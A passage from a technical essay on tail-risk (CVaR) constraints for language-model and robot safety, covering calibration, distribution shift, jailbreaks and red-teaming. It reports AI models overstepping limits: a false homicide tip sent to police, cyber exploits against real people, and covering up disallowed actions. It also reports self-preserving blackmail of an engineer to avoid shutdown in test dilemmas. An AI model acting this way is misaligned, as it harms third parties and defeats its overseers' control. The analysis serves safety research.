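People also tend to search for the harms they already have in mind. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, includes an incident that the company's safety instructions did not anticipate. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and it sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

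One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the website did not describe a suspect. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the Philadelphia police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

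Suppose a designer had turned Anthropic's list into a cost signal that adds 1 for each forbidden act. The model did not log in, open an account or buy anything, and it left the name and contact fields empty. Unless someone read "destructive" broadly enough to include a false statement, the episode's cost would have been zero, and every tail average would have been the same as if the model had done nothing. Anthropic does not state that a tail constraint was in use, so the incident is an example of an incomplete list of harms rather than a failed tail constraint.

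It was also far from a catastrophe. Anthropic says that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The police considered the false tip more serious. They stressed that the model had presented an invention as if it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Disagreements like this make it harder to assume that there is a single correct H against which designers could check a cost signal.

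Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the review started with cybersecurity tests and expanded to other runs with internet access. Reviewers first looked for incidents as severe as some that the company had already reported, and found none. They found the cases in the October report when they broadened the search to less severe behaviour on real websites. If a review like this reveals a harm that designers had not anticipated, they can then add it to the cost.

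Its results do not give an estimate of ε, however. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case it described. The tools are useful against a repeat of the same behaviour, but the test results provide little evidence about harms the review has not yet found.

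### Calibrating machine scores against human ratings

If the trouble is that a machine score differs from human judgement, designers can use human judgement to decide how far to trust the score. In conformal tail risk control, the method of Chen and colleagues, human ratings stand for the actual harm H, and the procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each of a set of sample prompts, and people rate the harm of every response.
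2. For a given threshold on the machine score, the designers keep only the responses that score below it. They record the worst human rating among the remaining responses to each prompt, or zero if none remain.
3. They calculate the CVaR of these ratings across all the prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. They try different thresholds and choose the highest one for which this total stays within the budget, at that threshold and at every lower one.
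5. In use, the system returns a response that scores below the threshold or declines to answer.

Lowering the threshold can only remove responses, so the worst remaining rating for a prompt never goes up. At the lowest setting, the system declines every prompt and the harm is zero.

The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the CVaR of human-rated harm stays within the budget. Chen and colleagues describe this as a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem for the main version holds only as the number of prompts grows towards infinity. They also test two more cautious versions whose margins are valid at any sample size. None of the versions relies on assumptions about the language model or requires the machine score to be good. If the score sorts responses badly, the designers have to set a low threshold and the system discards many harmless responses, but the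 guarantee still holds. Because step 2 uses the worst remaining response, the system can return any response that passes, such as the most informative one.

This addresses a distorted scale or a wrong order in the machine score, but only under certain conditions. The sample prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and Chen and colleagues say that the guarantee may fail when that distribution changes. The theorem also assumes that ratings have a maximum, so the human scale can saturate as well. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a budget of 0.15 and α = 0.1, up to 1.5% of responses could receive the highest rating if all the others received zero, and the ratings would not show whether those responses were offensive or lethal.

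The calibration counts a prompt as harmless if none of its candidate responses passes the threshold, on the assumption that the system will refuse. But the way to use the method that takes the least computation, as Chen and colleagues describe it, is to keep generating responses until one passes. On a prompt that almost always produces harmful text, the system could then, instead of refusing, return a harmful response that received a passing machine score.

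Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with 40 responses to each from the LLaMA 2 7B model. They used 60% of the prompts to set the threshold and the rest to test it. Because human ratings would have been expensive, they used scores from Detoxify, a publicly available toxicity classifier, in their place. The machine scores came from versions of Detoxify that they had retrained on biased data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, where 1 means that both sets rank the responses in the same order.

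On the test prompts, the CVaR of the simulated human ratings stayed within every budget tested, from 0.15 to 0.35, for the worst half, quarter and tenth. The main version came closest to the budget without exceeding it, so it needed the fewest attempts per prompt. The number of attempts fell as the correlation between machine scores and human ratings rose, so a better machine score means less computation. At a correlation of 0.57, the simulated human ratings also had a heavier tail than the machine scores. A designer who simply constrained the CVaR of the machine scores would have relied on the tail, where the two differed.

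These results show that the calibration works when one classifier stands in for people and prompts come from a fixed source. They do not extend to rare catastrophes. With 6,000 calibration prompts, the worst tenth contains 600 and the worst thousandth only six. If one prompt in 4,000 leads to a catastrophe, there is a 22% chance that the calibration prompts include none that do. If they include none, neither the CVaR nor the margin would reflect the danger, because the main version estimates its margin from the same ratings.

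Raters also have to recognise the harm. The false police tip was short, polite and vague, so a toxicity classifier would probably have given it a very low score. A human rater would have needed to know that the model was writing to a real police department and had witnessed nothing. Without that information, the tip would have counted as safe in the calibration.

### Taking CVaR over possible cost functions

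Because overstating harm is safe, designers could give a high cost to anything they have not shown to be harmless. This would cover some harms that nobody anticipated, but it could also make the system useless. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) mention a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. They propose a compromise between this worst-case reasoning and ignoring the uncertainty.

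Their setting is imitation learning, in which a system learns from demonstrations of a task. Many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, so their method, BROIL, assigns a probability to each candidate. It then looks for the policy that maximises:

λ E[performance] + (1 − λ) CVaR[performance]

BROIL computes both the average and the CVaR over the candidate reward functions. The CVaR here is the average performance under the least favourable ones. The designers set the balance between the two by choosing λ between 0 and 1. Brown and colleagues report that BROIL achieved better expected performance and robustness than earlier methods that either ignored uncertainty about the reward function or guarded against it.

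The same idea works for costs. Suppose a cleaning robot finds an unfamiliar marking on the floor. There is a 95% chance that the marking means nothing and a 5% chance that crossing it causes a harm of 500. A policy that crosses it in every episode has an average cost of 25 over the two possibilities, exactly on budget. The CVaR over the worst 5% of possibilities is 500, so a tail constraint would keep the robot away from the marking until its designers learned more.

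This tail concerns uncertainty about what is harmful, unlike the tail in the rest of the constraint literature, which concerns bad luck in an episode. BROIL averages performance over episodes for each candidate function. If the robot crosses the marking in only 1% of episodes, the average cost is 5 under the candidate that treats crossing as dangerous, and the policy passes. To guard against both uncertainty about harm and bad luck, designers could calculate the CVaR over episodes for each candidate and then take the CVaR over candidates. Using the worst 5% in both steps gives 100, and the policy fails. This method requires a good estimate of the tail of episodes under every candidate that matters.

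The original method solves a linear program, which works for small problems where the designers know how each action changes the situation. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces the linear program with gradual updates to the policy, so the method can handle continuous movement and environments whose behaviour the designers do not already know. It keeps the same objective, so it still depends on the list of candidates.

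The constraint can guard against a dangerous possibility only if that list includes it and gives it enough probability. If the designers give the dangerous interpretation of the marking a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, the CVaR over the worst 5% of possibilities is only 10, even for a policy that crosses the marking every time. Programs usually represent the probabilities with a finite sample of candidate functions, which may omit an unlikely candidate.

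A harm that appears in no candidate reward function has no effect at any risk level. Brown and colleagues build each reward function as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation. If the features for a web-browsing model were logins, new accounts, purchases and entries of personal data, the candidates would assign different costs to each of these, but all of them would assign zero cost to the false police tip.

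Brown and colleagues reply to the general worry by noting that features can be arbitrarily complex, and that in principle every combination of situation and action can have its own reward. That does put the true function among the candidates, but demonstrations then provide no direct evidence about situations they do not contain, so the probability of harm there comes entirely from the designers' prior assumptions. A designer who had never considered false tips would have had no reason to assume that submitting that form was more dangerous than submitting any other.

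## Failures missing from the training distribution

Even if the cost signal records every harm correctly, a tail constraint limits cost only over the episodes that designers sample in training. It still protects against some changes in conditions, up to a size that follows from a second way of writing CVaR.

### CVaR as the highest mean after a shift

Let P(e) be the probability of an episode e in training and Q(e) its probability in use. Suppose that use makes no episode more than 1/α times as likely as it was in training, so Q(e) ≤ P(e)/α for every e. The highest expected cost under any such Q equals the CVaR in training:

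CVaR_α(C) = max over Q of E_Q[C]

The reasoning has four steps:

1. To push the mean as high as possible, an adversary would first give the costliest episode its full permitted probability, P(e)/α.
2. It would do the same for the next costliest episode, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1.
3. At that point the chosen episodes have a total training probability of α, because multiplying α by 1/α gives 1.
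4. These are the worst α of episodes, and their relative frequencies have not changed, so their mean cost is the CVaR.

In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, the worst hundred consist of 95 with a cost of 20 and five with a cost of 400. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make each of these hundred episodes ten times as likely and remove the others. The mean cost is then 39, the same as the CVaR.

The strongest argument that tail constraints help when conditions change is that they limit mean cost under a whole range of shifts. A policy that satisfies CVaR_α(C) ≤ d keeps its mean cost within d under every shift that makes no episode more than 1/α times as likely as it was in training. Designers do not have to predict which conditions will change or estimate how likely each change is. If a delivery robot meets crowded corridors in 2% of training episodes and 20% of real ones, a constraint at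 α = 0.1 still bounds its mean cost, as long as the robot behaves in each kind of corridor as it did in training. An expected-cost constraint gives a much weaker guarantee. If costs are never negative, a tenfold shift can raise a mean cost of 25 to 250.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to reinforcement learning, where conditions can change at every step of an episode. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An adversary multiplies each step's probability by some factor, and the product of the factors along any episode cannot exceed 1/α. The highest expected cost the adversary can cause is again CVaR_α(C). The adversary may need to base its changes on the episode's history to reach this value, but it can never exceed it. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make one step ten times as likely,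 or two steps about 3.2 times as likely each.

Chow and colleagues note that robust methods that assume the worst outcome at every step are much more conservative. Per-token CVaR differs from CVaR over whole responses in the same way. A per-token tail at α = 0.1 guards against an adversary that makes every bad choice ten times as likely, so it can assign a high risk to harm that requires ten unlikely choices in a row.

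Chow and colleagues also tested the idea on a map of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, where a simulated vehicle sometimes slips in a random direction. Each move adds 1 to the vehicle's total cost, and hitting an obstacle adds 40 and ends the run. They computed one policy to minimise mean cost and one to minimise CVaR at α = 0.11, both on the original map. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times on maps altered this way. The mean-cost policy crashed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy five times, while the CVaR policy's successful routes had a 4% higher cost.

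The cautious policy gained a lot and gave up little, but the theorem does not explain why. Moving an obstacle makes a crash possible in a cell that was empty on the original map, where the probability of a crash during training was zero. The policy probably succeeded because it kept its distance from all the obstacles, and the new dangers were right next to the old ones. Designers can hope for the same benefit whenever unfamiliar dangers resemble familiar ones, but CVaR does not guarantee it.

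Ying and colleagues report similar gains for simulated robots when they disturbed the robots' movements or observations. Their theory measures a disturbance by how much probability it moves between outcomes, so it allows for entirely new outcomes. But the resulting bound on lost reward is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving 1% of the probability at each step permits a loss of almost twice the gap in expected reward between the best and worst situations. Their algorithm constrains the tail of reward over whole episodes, as a more practical substitute for controlling that gap directly.

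### Shifts larger than the allowance

The theorem's allowance is a ratio of frequency in use to frequency in training, so episodes that are rare in training can exceed it while still rare in use. Suppose one training prompt in 100,000 contains a particular jailbreak, a wording that gets around a model's safety training, and that the model always responds harmfully, at a cost of 10,000. If other responses cost nothing, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1, below the budget of 25. After release, the jailbreak spreads until one prompt in ten contains it. This 10,000-fold increase is a thousand times the allowance, and it raises the mean cost to 1,000. To cover this shift, designers would have needed α = 0.0001, where the CVaR is 1,000 and the policy would have failed the constraint.

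Small changes can also compound. If each step of an episode becomes 1% more likely, the whole episode becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely over 1,000 steps. It exceeds a tenfold allowance at step 232. This is the worst case, because every step becomes more likely. If a smoother floor instead raises a robot's chance of slipping from 1% to 1.01% per step, steps without a slip become slightly less likely, so an episode with 20 slips in 1,000 steps becomes only about 1.1 times as likely. A change uses up more of the allowance when it consistently makes harmful episodes more likely. Attackers who look for a model's weaknesses create this kind of change.

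An episode with a training probability of zero gets no weight in CVaR, however small α is, because any multiple of zero is zero. Language models give almost every possible response some probability, so their missing episodes come mainly from prompts, tools or settings left out of training. In practice, designers estimate CVaR from a sample, so a failure that could occur in training but is absent from the sample also gets no weight in the estimate.

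The guarantee weakens gradually if only part of a shift exceeds the allowance. Let s be the total probability, in use, above the permitted amounts, including all the probability of entirely new episodes. If costs lie between zero and M, the mean cost in use is at most d + sM. With d = 25 and M = 1,000, a 0.1% share of entirely new episodes raises the limit only to 26. In the jailbreak example, s is just under 10% and M is 10,000, so the limit is about 1,024. The limit therefore stays close to d when surprises are very rare or fairly mild, but designers cannot learn from the constraint whether they will be.

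### The tail after a shift

The theorem limits the mean cost in deployment, but people adopt a tail constraint because a mean can hide terrible episodes. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 250 in 1% of training episodes and nothing in the rest. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 25, which exactly meets the budget. If the bad episodes become ten times as common in deployment, the mean cost is 25, within the theorem's limit, but the worst tenth of episodes averages 250.

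If designers want to control the worst fraction β of episodes in deployment, after a shift that makes no episode more than k times as likely as it was in training, they need a stricter constraint during training.

1. The CVaR at level β in use is the highest mean that a further shift of up to 1/β could produce.
2. Together, the two shifts make an episode at most k/β times as likely as it was in training.
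3. The highest mean under any shift of that size is the training CVaR at level β/k.

So designers must train at α = β/k.

| Largest increase in any episode's probability (k) | α needed to limit the mean in use | α needed for the worst tenth in use | α needed for the worst hundredth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
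| 10,000 (the jailbreak) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

Setting α = 0.1 can control either the worst tenth of episodes under unchanged conditions or the average after a tenfold shift, but not the worst tenth after that shift. The smaller values of α in the table also require far more data, and they magnify any harm that the cost signal misses.

### Changed prompts and changed responses

For a language model, both the mix of prompts and the responses to a given prompt can change. Responses change if someone raises the model's sampling temperature, or asks the same question repeatedly and keeps the worst answer. Keeping the worst of ten answers makes no answer more than ten times as likely, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is an upper bound on the resulting expected loss.

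Tail risk computed separately for each prompt and then averaged over prompts accounts for changes in the responses but not in the mix of prompts. In the earlier example, model A always responds harmfully to one prompt in ten, at a cost of 100. At α = 0.1, its per-prompt figure is 10 and its pooled figure is 100. If users send only the dangerous prompts, each of these becomes ten times as likely and model A's mean cost rises to 100. The pooled figure is a correct upper bound on this new mean, but the per-prompt figure is too low, and it would still be 10 at any smaller α.

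Model B has the opposite weakness. Its mean cost stays at 10 whatever mix of prompts it receives, but a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting a harmful response. The expected cost of the worst of those ten responses is 65, which is below both models' pooled figure of 100 and model B's per-prompt figure, also 100.

The pooled tail covers changes in both the prompts users send and the answers they keep, as long as the two together make no prompt-answer pair more than 1/α times as common. At α = 0.1 the limit is tenfold, which allows for prompts that become twice as common and users who keep the worst of five answers. The pooled tail of risk-averse RLHF and RAD is therefore more useful than the per-prompt tail of Liu and colleagues when users change.

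Designers could also apply a budget to each prompt separately instead of to the average across prompts. If the CVaR for every training prompt is within d, the mean cost stays within d for any mix of those prompts, even if a jailbreak's share rises from one prompt in 100,000 to one in ten. This approach requires sampling many responses to every prompt, and it gives no guarantee for prompts absent from training.

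### Whether safety training carries over

Neural networks generalise from their training examples, so a policy can behave well in new situations even where no theorem guarantees it. How far safety training carries over to those situations is therefore an empirical question, and depends heavily on what the training contains.

In tests where Anthropic's Claude 4 models worked autonomously with tools, they sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in the models' safety training, which used data that was in great majority ordinary chat. A tail constraint on the chat data would have covered only the worst conversations, not these actions.

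Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehaviour on a test by training the model on examples that resembled it. Each example gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined the unethical option reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

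A dataset that looked much less like the test worked better. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this data matched the test result from about 85 million tokens of test-like data, and produced the best overall score on an older version of the automated audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

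Other indirect training, on documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training also improved behaviour on the test, even though the tasks never required the tools.

None of these experiments used a tail constraint, so they do not show whether emphasising the worst episodes improves or harms generalisation. They do show that a model can fail rarely on familiar cases and still fail elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Reweighting the test-like examples would not have added the advice data or the stories that reduced misbehaviour. The closest evidence on tail methods is RAD's small and uncertain advantage over Safe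 RLHF on HarmBench prompts that were in neither method's training data.

Serious failures have continued despite safety training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents alone do not show whether poor generalisation was the cause.

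In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, and optimise each method against several public benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark held back from training, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Training against tests can therefore reduce a failure outside those tests, at least when several tests measure it in different ways. For example, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three benchmarks for privacy violations. But the agents worked on failures that people had already identified, which nobody has done for a failure missing from the training distribution.

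### Searching for harmful responses

Defenders of tail constraints can reply that designers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, called RePULSe. It addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses and so receives fewer corrections.

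RePULSe trains two models together:

1. The main model writes responses, and ordinary reinforcement learning raises their average score.
2. A second model, the sampler, learns to write low-scoring responses that the main model might still produce. Its target is the main model's probability for a response multiplied by e^(−br), where r is the response's score and b sets how strongly the search favours low scores.
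3. The method reweights the sampler's responses to correct for differences between the sampler and this target.
4. Training then lowers the main model's probability of the bad responses.

Like CVaR, the target distribution changes the probabilities of responses, but it has no fixed limit like CVaR's, which can raise a probability by a factor of at most 1/α. With b = 1, the probability of a response that scores −5 is multiplied by a factor about 22,000 times as large as for one that scores +5. Zhao and colleagues also train the sampler to cover many kinds of bad response, because a search that kept finding the same kind would leave the others in place.

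In a small test, a model completed the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it to a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

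They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and attacks. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of very low scores, even though the main model received half as many updates as in the competing methods. The conclusion was similar when they measured CVaR instead. Attacks that automatically searched for a harmful suffix to add to a prompt also appeared to succeed less often.

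These results support the method as a way to reduce rare failures, but they provide less evidence about failures missing from the training distribution. The held-out prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, the attack test used only ten prompts, and the same reward model guided training and was used to identify bad responses. RePULSe searches for bad responses to prompts that designers supply, not for new prompts. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to become harder when the main model starts with a low probability of bad responses, because the sampler then has few examples to learn from. Catastrophic failures in a carefully trained model are likely to start with such a low probability.

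### Adding attacks to the training data

In red-teaming, people or other models look for new prompts that provoke failures. Some automated methods train a language model to write attacks, and others adjust the text of a prompt step by step to make a harmful response more likely. In adversarial training, designers add successful attacks to the training data and lower the probability of harmful responses to them. Zhao and colleagues see their sampler as complementary because it can find more of the harmful responses each attack might produce.

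Adding attacks to the training data can be much more efficient than reducing α. If a jailbreak makes up a fraction m of training prompts, a tail constraint at level α accounts for it growing to as much as m/α of prompts in use. Raising the jailbreak from one training prompt in 100,000 to one in 100 therefore lets α = 0.1 cover growth to one in ten, which required α = 0.0001 with the original data. It also makes the failure visible, because with the same loss of 10,000, the CVaR at α = 0.1 rises from 1 to 1,000 and the policy no longer passes.

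However, the measured tail then no longer reflects how often failures occur in ordinary use, and the benefit extends only to attacks that the search finds. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss important ones because it explores the wrong kind of attack or stops at a suboptimal solution. A search that finds no failures therefore does not show that none exist.

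### Forecasting failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues propose estimating how bad the worst prompts will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. This is useful even if the behaviour never appears in the test, because a probability of one in 10,000 is more worrying than one in a billion.

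One forecasting method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a given behaviour, fits a line to the ten highest probabilities after a transformation, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the method would predict 10⁻² among 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. A behaviour that was almost impossible to observe in the small test would then occur about one time in ten on the worst prompt of a larger deployment.

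Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of success among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts was too low in 72%. In a more realistic version, they repeatedly sampled whole responses and predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method was right in 75% of cases.

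The risk can also be large when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Forecasting can estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a test, which improves on a CVaR estimate that uses only observed costs. But like the tail constraint, it assumes that the distribution will not change. Jones and colleagues draw the test prompts and the later prompts from one distribution and leave shifts between the two to future work, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put it to new purposes. They also had to name each harmful behaviour before they could measure its probability.

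One proposal is to continue the measurements after release, using the prompts that people actually send. The forecasts would then reflect changes in use as they happen. Because the method tracks probabilities as well as outcomes, it could warn designers before the first failure. This would help with a jailbreak that spreads gradually, but not with one that succeeds the first time anyone tries it.

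## Choosing the risk level

A tail constraint catches a failure only if α is small enough for that failure to push the tail average over the budget. But a small α leaves designers with very few episodes from which to estimate that average or train a policy.

Suppose a policy fails in 0.05% of episodes (p = 0.0005), each failure costs 400, every other episode costs nothing and the budget is 25. At α = 0.1, failures make up one in 200 of the worst 10% of episodes, whose average cost is 2, so the policy easily meets the constraint. At α = 0.001, failures make up half of the worst 0.1% of episodes, whose average cost is 200, so the policy violates the constraint.

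If a designer tests this policy on 100 episodes, the worst tenth (α = 0.1) contains ten episodes to average. The worst thousandth (α = 0.001) is a tenth of one episode, so there is nothing to average. The failure also has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the test (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Sample sizes

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A designer who sees no failures in n episodes can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For 100 episodes, that limit is 3%, which is 60 times the true rate in the example.

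Confirming the earlier limit of 250 catastrophes per million episodes, from the formula αd/L, would take about 12,000 episodes without a catastrophe. If one catastrophe occurs, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 19,000 episodes.

| Risk level α | Tail episodes in a test of 100 | Test size that gives ten tail episodes | Failure-free episodes needed to show a failure rate below α |
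|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | about 30 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 10 million | about 3 million |

Designers could instead keep α = 0.1 and assign the failure a much larger cost, such as 10,000. The failure then adds 50 to the true tail average, enough to break the constraint. But a test of 100 episodes still misses the failure about 95% of the time, and the estimated tail average then omits the 50. When the test includes one failure, that failure adds 1,000 to the average of the ten worst episodes, so the estimate is right only when averaged over many tests.

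Training has the same difficulty. Risk-averse RLHF scores 128 responses in each round, so at α = 0.001 only about one round in eight would include any response from the worst thousandth. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* derives that, for a fixed policy, the variance of a CVaR estimate relative to its squared size is proportional to 1/(αn), where n is the number of episodes. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes 100 times as many episodes for the same relative precision.

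That paper's method, which uses the mean and variance of all costs instead, met its 2% limit on violations in 100% of training runs on the battery task, 87% on a navigation task and 87% on the icy grid. The same kind of algorithm with a CVaR constraint met the limit in 0%, 87% and 53% of runs, respectively. However, the paper's method lowered the reward on the navigation task from 6.4 to 4.0. Its advantage also depends on most episodes having some cost. If a policy is harmless except when it fails, only the failures provide information about the mean and variance, and they are still scarce.

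### Optimising a noisy estimate

Choosing a policy because its estimated tail risk is low makes that estimate less trustworthy. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, showed this using simulated investments whose true loss distribution they knew. They generated 50 price histories for five assets. For each history, they found the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR among those with an expected return of 0.4% a month, and calculated its true CVaR. They supplied the true average returns, so they had to estimate only the tail.

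The table gives the ranges across the 50 histories in a market with a 5% chance of a crash each month. Losses are percentages of the amount invested and can exceed 100% because the portfolios may sell borrowed assets.

| Months of data | Estimated CVaR of the chosen portfolio | True CVaR of the chosen portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% to 50% | 27% to 106% |
| 200 | 18% to 50% | 27% to 44% |
| 400 | 19% to 39% | 27% to 34% |

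Lim and colleagues used the worst 1% of months, which is half a month in a 50-month history. The estimate is then the loss in the worst month, and the optimiser searches for a portfolio that happened to do well in that month. They also compared optimised portfolios with randomly chosen ones in a market without crashes. The estimates were slightly too low on average for the random portfolios and generally much further below the truth for the optimised ones.

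Minimising variance, which uses every month of data, produced a true CVaR of 27% to 30% from only 50 months in the crash market, so a cruder measure controlled the tail better than CVaR did. The published version, *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), is subtitled "Coherent but fragile". "Coherent" means that CVaR satisfies a set of axioms, one of which is that the risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. These axioms concern the true distribution and do not prevent errors in estimating it.

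This problem affects reinforcement learning in a simulator less, because each update can use new episodes. The problem returns when designers choose between trained policies. If they compare 20 versions on 100 episodes each and keep the one with the lowest tail cost, they will favour versions whose failures happened not to appear in those episodes. Testing the chosen version on new episodes removes that bias, but the 3/n limit still applies.

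### One model for many risk levels

Liu and colleagues postpone the choice of α by training one language model that takes α as an input. Their objective is:

maximise E[CVaR_α(G)], with the expectation over prompts and over values of α

G is the reward for a response minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Higher rewards are better here, so CVaR is the average over the lowest-scoring fraction α of responses to a prompt. Each round of training has four steps:

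1. The algorithm draws a batch of prompts and a risk level for each one.
2. The model writes several responses to each prompt, with the risk level as an additional input.
3. A second network predicts the threshold η below which the worst α of responses to that prompt should fall.
4. The algorithm gives each response the value η minus its shortfall below η divided by α, and updates both networks to raise the average value.

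The risk level, α, changes the model's weights directly. A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters. Writing α into the prompt instead gave less reliable control.

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and extended them to Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in appendices. Two of the tasks, continuing IMDB film reviews and web text, follow the tests of risk-averse RLHF. The third, called Safe-RLHF, is to avoid harmful answers across 19 categories. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. For comparison, they trained separate models at fixed levels with risk-averse RLHF. The table gives tail scores averaged over five seeds, where higher is better.

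| Level used in training | Safe-RLHF, scored at α = 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, scored at α = 0.8 | IMDB, scored at α = 0.2 | IMDB, scored at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| α as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

A poor choice of α can substantially hurt performance. On Safe-RLHF, the model trained at 0.9 scores 5.57 on the worst fifth of responses, while the model trained at 0.1 scores 8.48, and the standard deviations across seeds are only about 0.2. On IMDB the order reverses at α = 0.8, where training at 0.9 gives 0.89 and training at 0.1 gives 0.79, but the standard deviations are about 0.25, so the reversal may be noise.

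Training at α = 0.1 also beat training at α = 0.9 on Safe-RLHF when the test used α = 0.8. This is surprising because training at 0.9 optimises almost exactly what that test measures. The model trained at 0.9 probably didn't reach the best policy available to it. In these experiments, a small α reduced broader performance little or not at all, but that may not hold for a fully optimised model.

The single conditioned model nearly matched specialists trained at each test level. On Safe-RLHF at α = 0.2, it scored 8.54 and the specialist 8.58. These scores came from the same scorer used in training, so Liu and colleagues also had a separate language model, Gemma 4, rate the safety of responses. At that level, the specialist won 56.4% of comparisons with the conditioned model, the best of the five fixed-level models won 41.5%, and the original model won none. The gains therefore also appear under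 a separate scorer, although a win rate does not measure the tail.

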